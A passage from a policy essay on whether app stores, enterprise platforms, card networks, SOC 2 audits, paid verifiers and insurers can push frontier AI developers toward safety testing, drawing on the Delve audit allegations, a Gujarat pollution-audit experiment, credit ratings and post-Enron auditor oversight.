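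**App stores** resemble browser root stores most closely, because Apple and Google review apps before admitting them and can remove them later. Both removed Parler in January 2021, and Apple readmitted it a few months later after Parler tightened its moderation. This suggests that an app store could make a developer change a chatbot feature, such as one that encourages children to keep talking. It would have less influence over the model, which runs on the developer's servers and can change without an update to the app. Users could also open the chatbot in a browser, and business customers don't need the app. Google would be judging chatbots that compete with its own, Gemini. Governments might not support a strict app store either, since EU competition rules have forced Apple to allow alternative stores on iPhones.

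**Large enterprise platforms**, such as Microsoft's office software or Salesforce, put other companies' models into products that businesses already use. They have some reason to demand proof of safety, because their customers will blame them when an AI agent deletes the wrong files. They can also negotiate for test results that an ordinary buyer would never see. Switching is becoming easier, which makes a threat to drop one developer more believable. In 2025, Microsoft began offering Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's in its office assistant. But Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI and Salesforce has invested in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Developers can also sell to businesses directly.

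### How long would a platform have to refuse a model?

A platform that carries only part of a developer's sales must exclude a model for a long time to make even a short delay worthwhile for the developer. In the earlier example, a developer lost $250 million in sales by waiting a month for tests to finish. Suppose a cloud platform would carry 20% of the new model's sales and refuses to offer it until the tests are done. The developer would lose only $50 million that month if it launched elsewhere at once, so it would rather do that than wait.

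The platform would have to exclude the model for five months in total to make waiting worthwhile for the developer, since five months at $50 million a month equals the $250 million cost of the delay. In general, a platform that carries a share *s* of sales and wants a delay of *d* months must threaten to exclude the model for at least *d*/*s* months. This assumes the developer is certain to be caught and gets no other benefit from complying. If half the platform's customers bought the model elsewhere, the exclusion would have to last ten months, and the platform would lose its own income from the model during that time.

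If several platforms applied the same rule, their combined share would be much larger and they could use shorter exclusions. The browser makers all adopted the same 13-month limit, which also meant that no browser lost users by being stricter than the rest.

Browsers also had precise rules to enforce. Anyone with the right software can check whether a certificate lacks a required field or lasts too long. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no comparable test for unsafe models, so a cloud provider that wanted to exclude them would have to write one or trust somebody else's judgement. Cloud providers, developers and outside evaluators could set up a forum to agree on such tests. But if developers could veto its rules and cloud providers were unwilling to impose stricter ones on their own, a costly safety requirement would probably fail, as the 13-month limit on certificate lifetimes did when certificate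 authorities had the deciding vote.

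## What happens when buyers and payment networks demand proof of security?

Shops that accept payment cards must follow a security standard that the card networks wrote. Software companies that sell to large businesses usually have to produce an auditor's report on how they protect customers' data. Both demands come through contracts. They reach far more companies than browsers' rules for certificate authorities do, but the businesses that make them often check the proof they receive less carefully than browsers do.

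### From the card network to the merchant

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers how companies store, send and protect card details. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up a council in 2006 to maintain it. The council cannot punish a merchant, but the networks can, through a chain of contracts. A network lets an acquiring bank process card payments, and the bank signs up merchants. If a merchant breaks the rules, the network charges the bank, and the bank takes the money from the merchant.

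Genesco, an American shoe retailer, paid about $13 million under this arrangement after hackers broke into its payment systems in 2010. Visa charged the money to Genesco's two acquiring banks, and Genesco had agreed to cover their losses. Only $10,000 of it was fines for breaking the standard, and the rest was to compensate the banks that had issued the affected cards. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that it had followed the standard and that Visa could not prove the thieves had taken the card data.

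The networks can also cut a company off. In 2005 Visa and American Express said they would stop working with CardSystems, a payment processor, after a breach that exposed up to 40 million card numbers. CardSystems' chief executive told Congress that the company faced extinction, and a competitor bought it within months.

Card theft often costs cardholders and their banks more than it costs the shop, so the shop has too little reason to spend on security. PCI DSS partly corrects this because the banks that issue cards belong to the same networks and can recover some of their losses through those networks. Private rules can therefore protect outsiders when someone who covers their losses is part of the chain of contracts.

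Merchants complain that the networks wrote the rules in their own favour. The National Retail Federation, which represents American retailers, told a congressional hearing in 2009 that card companies should stop making shops keep card data if they wanted thieves to have less to steal. In 2016 it urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, not to rely on PCI DSS, because the networks controlled the council that wrote it.

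Cisero's, a restaurant in Utah, took a similar complaint to court. Visa and Mastercard had penalised its bank over a suspected theft of card data, and the bank took about $10,000 from the restaurant's account and sued for roughly $80,000 more. The owners replied that two investigations had found no proof of theft and that they had never seen the rules they had supposedly broken.

The merchants have a good point about procedure, since a network writes the rules, decides whether someone broke them and sets the charge for breaking them. But the rules also serve merchants, who need customers to trust cards. Morse and Raval (2012), in *Private ordering in light of the law*, judged that the private system had worked well enough to make cards a trusted way to pay. They also noted that small firms find it harder than large ones to afford security, and thought neither private rules nor legislation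 could easily solve this.

### Do merchants comply?

Many merchants don't comply fully. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites a Verizon report which found that 32.4% of organisations complied fully in 2022. The paper compares PCI DSS with three regimes that have legal force and concludes that stronger enforcement goes with better results, but the scores it compares measure very different things.

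| Regime | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | 32% | Organisations in full compliance in 2022 |
| HIPAA (US health data law) | 92% | A formula based on 22 penalties among 2.5 to 3 million organisations |
| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity directive) | 70% | EU countries expected to have put the directive into national law by the end of 2025 |
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | 87% | The same formula, based on 493 penalties among 36.7 million companies |

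Only the first score measures how many organisations comply. The formula for HIPAA and the GDPR is

score = 1 − 10,000 × (penalties ÷ organisations)

The multiplier of 10,000 is arbitrary. HIPAA would score 99% with a multiplier of 1,000 and about 20% with 100,000. The formula also gives regulators lower scores the more often they punish, and a perfect score if they never do, so it cannot show that enforcement improves compliance. Park and Hastings also cite a 2019 survey in which only 42% of organisations could answer people's requests for their own data within the GDPR's one-month limit. That is much closer to the PCI DSS figure. The PCI DSS measure is itself harsh, because a company that misses one requirement does not count as fully compliant.

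The comparison therefore doesn't show that legal regimes outperform PCI DSS. Still, if the Verizon figure is roughly right, about two-thirds of the organisations it covers fell short in 2022. A plausible reason, offered by Park and Hastings, is that the acquiring bank has to police a merchant whose business it wants to keep. Industry sources put fines at $5,000 to $100,000 a month, though the council publishes no schedule. A large retailer could pay even the top rate for years with little effect on its finances.

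Park and Hastings recommend an independent monitor and public disclosure of who complies. They prefer disclosure to heavier fines, which they worry might lead merchants to stop taking cards. That seems unlikely for most shops, since the paper reports that cards account for 57% of retail transactions.

The networks have much more leverage after a breach, as Genesco's bill shows. But a merchant can gamble that no breach will happen, and many apparently do. Relying on penalties after the harm would work badly for frontier AI, where one release could do more damage than the developer could ever repay. The monthly fines would hardly matter either, since a month's delay in the earlier example cost a developer $250 million in sales, 2,500 times the highest monthly fine.

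### What a SOC 2 report tells a buyer

Business customers cannot inspect every supplier's computers, so they ask for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US association, publishes the standards for these reports. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains that a licensed accountant must examine the supplier's controls and sign an opinion on them. The opinion is supposed to provide as much assurance as an audit of a company's accounts.

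A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The supplier can have the accountant examine one or more of security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and the accuracy of processing. Two companies with SOC 2 reports may therefore have passed different examinations, which is why Pawlicki objects to calling the report a certification.

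A buyer would have to read a supplier's SOC 2 report to know what it covers. *A Control-Driven Framework for Secure SaaS Onboarding in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes how a careful company might vet a supplier. The company first rates the risk of using the supplier, then sends a questionnaire, reviews the SOC 2 report, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk before it signs a contract. After signing, it separately checks that its own staff have set the software up securely.

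Few organisations have enough staff to do all this for every supplier. *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024) examined how universities buy educational software. Some ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, while others accept the supplier's own assessment or a 300-item questionnaire. University staff said they could not keep reviewing the answers by hand because "there's too many vendors". *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of Danish software suppliers, describes the questionnaires as generic and aimed more at compliance than at security.

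In *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, Chio (2026) writes that once a supplier hands over its SOC 2 report, everyone relaxes and moves on. Chio runs a company that sells software for assessing suppliers, so he benefits if buyers think their current checks are poor. But his description fits what the universities reported, and a buyer with hundreds of suppliers can hardly examine each one further.

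### The Delve affair

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI to prepare companies for SOC 2 and similar audits in days. By January 2026 it said it had over 1,000 customers, and investors had valued it at $300 million. On 18 March 2026 deepdelver (2026), an anonymous author who worked for one of its clients, accused the company of fraud in *Delve*, alleging that it invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and sent them to accounting firms that signed without checking.

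The evidence came largely from client reports leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical passages, including the same grammatical mistakes. All 259 Type II reports gave the auditor's conclusions in the same words, including a sentence with a word missing.

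Deepdelver also described being a customer. Delve first asked for $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then $13,000, then $6,000 when it learned that the client was considering a competitor. For that price it added a test of the client's defences and an ISO 27001 certificate, another proof of security that buyers often request. The software supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, and the client only had to accept them.

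deepdelver admits that colleagues knew the policies they adopted were inaccurate but lacked the time to rewrite them. The company also closed sales with the help of a web page that listed security measures it didn't have. The admission makes the account more believable, since it embarrasses the author's own employer. It also suggests that some of Delve's customers were not simply victims.

Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve denied the allegations in a response published on 20 March. Delve described its templates as starting points that customers had to revise, and said that overlap between reports was normal. It added that clients could choose their own auditors, and that the firms in its network were independent and also worked with other compliance companies. Sherry also notes speculation that the anonymous author had links to a competitor.

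Templates could explain why so many reports described security measures in the same way. They explain identical conclusions less well, because an auditor is supposed to reach those independently for each client. Even so, a copied conclusion doesn't prove that nobody did any testing. IANS also reports a more damaging allegation, that some conclusions were written before the period they covered had ended. If that is true, the auditors could not have based them on the full period.

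Some facts are better established. Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak in December 2025 but insisted the reports were valid. Wispr Flow, a client that makes dictation software, reviewed its own security after the article appeared and found gaps between its policies and its practice. Gazetteer SF's *Doomsday for Delve* describes how a reporter contacted all 11 clients named in the article. Only a handful replied, and none defended Delve. Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, ended the relationship, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*.

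LiteLLM, which makes software that connects applications to AI models, had used Delve for two certifications. Digital Today reports that LiteLLM decided to leave Delve shortly after attackers put password-stealing malware into the open-source version of LiteLLM's product, and that Delve offered all its customers free repeat audits. LiteLLM's chief executive confirmed that the company was moving to Vanta, another compliance company, and looking for independent auditors (Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*). Nobody has shown that a proper audit would have prevented the attack, though the timing looks bad for Delve.

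Clients and investors acted on the allegations before any authority did. Chio still described the allegations as unproven in May 2026, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on them since.

### Why the cheapest report sells

A month before the Delve article, several accountants warned of the problem in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. They described dozens of software vendors that promised reports within weeks or even hours, and small accounting firms that signed large numbers of the reports. They said a cheap report could satisfy a contract and still leave the client with obvious weaknesses. These accountants have a reason to criticise the cheap firms because they compete with them, but the economics support their concern.

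Suppose a thorough audit costs $50,000 and a superficial one costs $6,000, and either will usually win a contract worth $200,000 in profit. The superficial audit saves the supplier $44,000. If one buyer in twenty reads the report closely enough to reject it, the supplier loses $10,000 on average, so the superficial audit is still more profitable. More than 22% of buyers would have to reject it before the thorough audit paid for itself. A supplier that cares about security may still pay for the better audit.

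This qualifies the earlier calculation about customer demand, because a developer has no reason to accept a month's delay for a certificate, however valuable, if it can get one without the delay. A lenient auditor would save the developer the cost of the delay as well as part of the audit fee, so the developer would be much more tempted to look for one than a software start-up is.

Secrecy also makes bad reports harder to detect. Suppliers show SOC 2 reports only to selected readers, such as customers, so each buyer sees its own supplier's report and cannot easily notice that hundreds of others contain the same mistakes. Outsiders could compare those reports only after a leak. Browser makers solved a similar problem by requiring certificate authorities to use publicly searchable logs.

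The AICPA has since tried to make such comparisons routine. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that accountants who review other firms' work should now look for warning signs such as impossibly short schedules. If they find any, they may compare about five of a firm's reports with one another. A firm that uses identical risk assessments and tests for different clients has not met professional standards and may have to correct its procedures.

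The reform should catch the crudest copying. It also shows that SOC 2 has legal backing that most AI evaluation lacks. State law reserves the work for licensed accountants, so someone who signs a fraudulent report risks more than losing a client. Pawlicki says that most firms do the work properly, and the Delve affair doesn't show otherwise. The accounting profession can improve the reports, but buyers still have to care what they contain.

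### What AI buyers pay to avoid

A bank that buys access to a frontier model worries about leaks of its customers' data, wrong answers, outages and AI agents that damage its files. It has a reason to pay for protection because it would bear much of the cost of any of these. OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports, which address some of these worries but do not cover whether a model could help a stranger attack a hospital's computers.

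Developers have made concessions to business customers. In August 2025 Anthropic decided to train its models on consumers' conversations unless they opted out, but it exempted business and government customers. OpenAI had stopped training on business customers' data by default in 2023, and in 2025 it began letting European businesses keep their data in Europe. Developers probably give up something useful when they promise not to train on customers' data. Consumers, who cannot negotiate individually, received weaker protections than businesses did.

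This protection did not extend to authors with copyright claims over training data. Businesses feared that authors might sue them for using AI-generated text, and several developers promised to cover these customers' legal costs. Authors whose books had been used in training still had to sue. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, which concerned pirated copies. The court had far more influence in that case than any customer's purchasing department.

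Most of the worst harms from frontier models would fall on people who are not customers. A buyer might share the losses in a large enough disaster, but its refusal to buy would barely change the odds of one. The buyer may even prefer a model with weaker safeguards, because it refuses fewer legitimate requests.

Grok, the chatbot owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, caused harm of this kind. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) cites a non-profit's estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate did not cover whether the people shown had consented, but the two states allege that Grok made such images of children and of adults who had not consented. The users who asked for the images got what they wanted, so they had no reason to demand a safer product.

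The lawsuits still depend heavily on what the companies told their customers. Virginia's case rests entirely on alleged false statements and concealment, while Oregon also challenges the product's design. The FTC has used a similar approach for two decades. NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), part of a US government report, describes dozens of FTC cases over data security and privacy, including some against companies that broke public promises. The FTC required outside audits in many of these cases. A security claim made to win customers can therefore become a legal obligation, but a company that promises nothing about strangers is harder to sue in this way.

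### What large buyers have asked for

Governments are the buyers most likely to consider harm to the wider public, but their demands on AI developers have been mixed. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines a standard factsheet that some American local governments ask AI suppliers to complete. Because suppliers describe their own products, the factsheet is weaker evidence than even a cheap audit. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to require that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral, and to ask suppliers for documents such as model descriptions. The instructions did not make purchases depend on a developer's release schedule.

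*Wired* reported in August 2025 that the US government's purchasing agency had dropped a planned agreement for Grok after the chatbot praised Hitler. The White House then told the agency to bring Grok back, and the agency announced a deal in September. The setback probably had some effect on Grok's developer, but it was too short to put much pressure on the company.

In the best-known contract dispute of 2026, the buyer wanted fewer restrictions. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department, so the government had another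 supplier. A large buyer can clearly punish a developer for refusing its demands.

None of these cases shows a buyer making a frontier developer delay a model for safety testing. Some customers may have won changes in confidential contracts, but these would more likely concern data or reliability than a launch date, since a customer that distrusts a new model can often keep using the old one. According to Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA is helping to pilot an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, with a full launch expected in early 2027. Buyers may then have a better document to ask for.

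Payment companies have forced at least one AI company to protect people who were not its customers. Civitai, a website where people share AI image models, lost its card processor in May 2025 after a dispute over sexual content. It then banned models designed to imitate real people, and said the payment companies it was negotiating with required this. This looks like constraint, because the site gave up popular material. Payment companies had their own reputations to consider. They had faced public criticism over sexual content since at least 2020, when Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub.

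Payment companies would find it harder to pressure a frontier developer. Many of the developer's business customers could pay by bank transfer. Payment companies can also recognise a forbidden image, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a new model is safe to release.

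## Does it matter that the developer chooses and pays its inspector?

An auditor that gives its client an unfavorable report may lose the client. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and six companies have promised to hire one by the end of the year. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls it is now checking, or one that agrees to leave the largest risks out of its report.

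Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and could gain from stricter entry rules. So could the technology auditor who argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from rivals who skip the work. But people who don't sell audits make a similar objection. Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) applies it to independent verification organisations, private bodies that governments would license to assess AI developers. Under the leading plans, including the FRONTIER Act in Congress, the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier. A verifier that depends on repeat business would then have a reason to be lenient, and a developer could shop around for a lenient verifier.

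Evaluators can have ties to developers that don't pay them. METR takes no payment from developers, but Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would jeopardise their access to the next model. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that some evaluators may come from AI companies and still hold shares in them, while others may later take jobs at companies they have assessed.

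### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters that a company chooses and pays its inspector comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

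*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in an experiment with all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use private audit firms. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants were under new rules, while the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy: the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

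Near the end, the colleges checked a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not know their readings might be checked. At these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. For particulates, J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* reports that auditors put 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%. Low prices help to explain this. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements. Delve is accused of a similar trade in cheap reports.

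Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India* reports that most of the reduction was in water pollutants, which the regulator treated as a priority.

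Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant had not chosen or paid it, so the new rules did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

The reforms came as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditor. The fee also nearly doubled, which let auditors afford to do the work and gave them more to lose by cheating. The accuracy bonuses seem to have helped separately, though the evidence for that is not experimental. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. An auditor could take both the flat fee and a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and could still win business through a reputation for leniency if auditors were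 not randomly assigned.

The plants had a strong reason to care about accurate reports because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. In the compliance inequality, a more honest auditor raises p, the chance of detection and punishment, but does not increase S, the loss from punishment. If Gujarat's regulator had never punished anyone, the plants would probably have ignored the reports. Similarly, a perfectly honest AI verifier could fail to delay a launch if nobody enforced its findings.

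3ie, an organisation that helped to fund the study, lists an improved audit system in Gujarat among its effects.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors use the grades, but the companies and banks that issue the bonds usually pay the agencies. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and needed the top grade, triple-A, to sell most of these securities to cautious buyers such as pension funds. A bank could ask several agencies what grade to expect and then hire only those whose answer it liked. According to the official US inquiry into the crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that grade.

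The payment system was not the only cause. The agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, and an agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that money affected the grades. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. Strobl and Xia compared the grades that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The grades differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

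Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012) models how this happens. An agency learns privately whether an investment is good or bad and offers the issuer a grade, which the issuer can buy and publish. If the agency inflates the grade of a bad investment, it earns a fee now but risks losing future business if the investment fails, so it inflates when the fee exceeds the expected loss. That happens more often in a boom, when few investments fail, and when many investors take grades at face value. A second agency can make the market less efficient, because the issuer can then buy just the better of two grades.

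### Shopping among honest verifiers

A developer can gain from shopping among verifiers even if every verifier reports its results honestly. Suppose that each of three verifiers has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe developer, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all three fail it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An unsafe developer that can try all three and hide the failures therefore passes about 49% of the time.

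| Rule | Chance that an unsafe developer gets a pass |
|---|---|
| Somebody else assigns one verifier | 20% |
| The developer tries up to three and needs one pass | 49% |
| The developer tries up to five and needs one pass | 67% |
| The developer must pass all three | 0.8% |

Five is a realistic number, since Weil reports that Connecticut's new pilot scheme may approve up to five verifiers.

Shopping also raises the penalty a private body needs to deter a breach. In the earlier example, a developer that hid its breach stood to save $250 million in sales. If the body had an 80% chance of catching the breach and punished every breach it caught, a penalty of about $313 million would deter the developer. If the chance of catching it were 51%, the penalty would have to be about $488 million.

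Real verifiers would probably use similar tests and make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from shopping around. If they made exactly the same mistakes, a second opinion wouldn't help the developer or the public. Differences in strictness increase the gain. If the three verifiers wrongly passed 5%, 20% and 50% of unsafe developers, an unsafe developer that knew this would choose the most lenient and pass half the time. Random assignment would cut its chance of passing to 25%.

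### Financial auditing after Enron

The United States responded to the Enron accounting scandal by checking auditors, but it still let companies pay them. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts from investors. Koivula and Tlaie recall that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

The following year, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit supervised by the US stock market regulator. The board decides who may audit listed companies, inspects a selection of their audits, and can fine audit firms or bar them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. It is funded mainly by compulsory fees on listed companies, so an unhappy audit firm cannot cut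 its budget. Brundage and colleagues use the PCAOB as the model for the "auditor of auditors" they want for AI.

The act also restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to audit clients. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and it required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years. A company can still keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the stock market regulator testified in favour of making companies change firms, but Congress left this out. The EU later required companies to change firms, normally after ten years. Studies of such rules have produced mixed results, partly because a new auditor needs time to learn how the client works.

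There is decent evidence that the oversight helped. DeFond and Lennox, in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), found that more than 600 small auditors left the market and that they had done worse work than those that stayed. Some countries kept the board's inspectors out, so Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) could compare auditors of US-listed foreign companies that were open to inspection with those that were not. The auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls.

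Inspectors still found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for some part of its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board deliberately selects riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. A gap in the evidence also does not mean that the accounts were wrong.

Audit firms take the inspections seriously. KPMG, one of the four largest, paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, in part because senior staff had used leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect.

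### A handful of clients

AI verifiers are likely to depend on each client much more than a large accounting firm does. International ethics rules for accountants consider a firm's independence threatened if one listed client supplies more than 15% of its fees for two years running. A verifier with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it.

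Suppose a verifier has five equal clients and finds a serious problem at one of them. If it refuses to pass that developer, it loses a fifth of its income. If it grants a false pass, it loses nothing unless the truth comes out, in which case it loses all its clients. A verifier that cared only about money would be honest only if the chance of exposure were above 20%. With 100 equal clients, the threshold would be 1%.

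Many evaluators probably chose the work because the risks of AI worry them, and donations pay for part of the field. But the organisations are small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Losing one developer's cooperation could end a large part of such a group's work, even if the developer had never paid it.

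### Would reputation and licences be enough?

Supporters of licensed verifiers expect competition to make the verifiers better. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, predicts a "race to the top" on evaluations in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. A verifier with a poor reputation would lose business, and the government could revoke the licence of one that graded too easily.

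Whether competition makes verifiers stricter or more lenient depends on who chooses them. If hospitals and banks chose, they might well prefer a strict verifier, but a developer with a launch date to meet has less reason to.

Reputation also has a mixed record as a check on inspectors. Arthur Andersen had been in business for almost ninety years when the Enron scandal destroyed it. Its collapse may have made other auditors more careful, but the risk of ruin had not kept Andersen honest. The big rating agencies are still in business despite their part in the financial crisis.

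Gujarat provides a more direct test of licensing. Under the old rules, the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and void its reports for other plants. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors still falsified their reports. The regulator considered audits too unreliable to use, so it hardly reviewed them, and auditors that lied ran little risk of punishment.

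Weil doubts that a government could do much better with AI. To police verifiers, it would need the expertise to question their technical judgements, and a government with that expertise would have less reason to rely on private verifiers. But checking a sample takes far fewer experts than doing all the work. If a verifier had falsified ten tests and inspectors repeated a random fifth of all its tests, they would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the falsified ones.

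Inspectors could check a verifier's results on tests with clear answers, provided that the developer kept the same version of the model available. It would be much harder to check a verifier's opinion that a safeguard is good enough, because no second measurement can settle it. Licensing would therefore probably work better against invented results than against generous judgements.

California will soon have a sanction of this kind. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. The law also sets standards for auditors' independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all.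 No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers there are still learning about the pitfalls. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that the register will matter much more if somebody regularly checks the auditors' work.

### Separating the verifier from its client

The proposal closest to the Gujarat reform is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (28 September 2026). It recommends a federal clearinghouse, funded by an industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers would no longer choose their auditor, so a reputation for leniency would not bring an auditor more work.

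But the fee is voluntary, so careful developers might join while the developer that most needed a strict auditor could stay out and keep hiring its own. To prevent this, a law or a group of large customers would have to make participation a condition of doing business. The proposal relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more political influence. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight could face the same influence, and it would control every auditor's workload.

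Random assignment also needs several qualified candidates. Brundage and colleagues describe a field of specialists, in which Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. If only one group can do a particular test well, random assignment will either pick that group every time or sometimes pick a worse one.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that a common fund choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. They say this is close to the average amount that the large American companies in the S&P 500 pay for auditing. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would provide the first money. But if contributions stayed voluntary, a developer that disliked an assessor's findings could threaten to stop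 paying, which would put pressure on the fund instead of the assessor. A compulsory levy would prevent this. Brundage and colleagues list levies, insurers and regulators among the possible sources of money, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence on how they compare.

A fixed term would stop a developer from dismissing its verifier before the term ends. It would do little for the verifier's independence if the developer also picked the replacement, since a verifier nearing the end of one contract would still want to attract the next client. Gujarat's three-year limit had this weakness.

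Publication is cheaper and would not require a new institution. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro favoured making issuers pay for credit ratings in advance and requiring disclosure of every rating. These two measures work best together. New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to charge in advance in 2008, but an issuer that has paid for a bad rating can still hide it unless somebody publishes it. For AI, a public register could list each verifier a developer hired, what the verifier examined and what it concluded, including audits that the developer ended early. This would reveal whether developers were shopping around for favourable verifiers, without exposing trade secrets.

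A developer can also get a favourable report by limiting what the verifier examines, even if it cannot choose the verifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour. Whoever assigns the verifier should therefore also set a minimum scope.

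Liability for false findings would make a verifier pay if it carelessly or dishonestly passed a developer. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay nearly $1.4 billion to settle government claims over its ratings before the financial crisis. The settlement came at least seven years after most of those ratings, and such a long delay weakens the deterrent. A court also cannot collect more than a verifier owns, and a group of 30 people would go bankrupt long before it covered the damages from a serious accident. Weil would therefore give the verifier's job to insurers, who would have their own capital at risk.

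## Can insurers make developers more careful?

An insurer that covers a developer's legal liability pays when the developer harms someone, so it has its own reason to check how careful the developer is. Insurers have shaped safety rules this way for more than a century. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of American fire codes. In 1896, fire insurers founded the body that writes many of these codes, and state and local governments usually turn its model codes into law.

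### How an insurer governs

An insurer can inspect a developer's tests and security before it agrees to insure a new AI agent. It can base the premium on what it finds and make the developer pay the first part of any loss. It can require a safeguard, such as human approval before the agent transfers money, and reject a claim if the developer switched the safeguard off. It can also exclude a type of harm, such as cyberattacks, or refuse to insure the developer at all.

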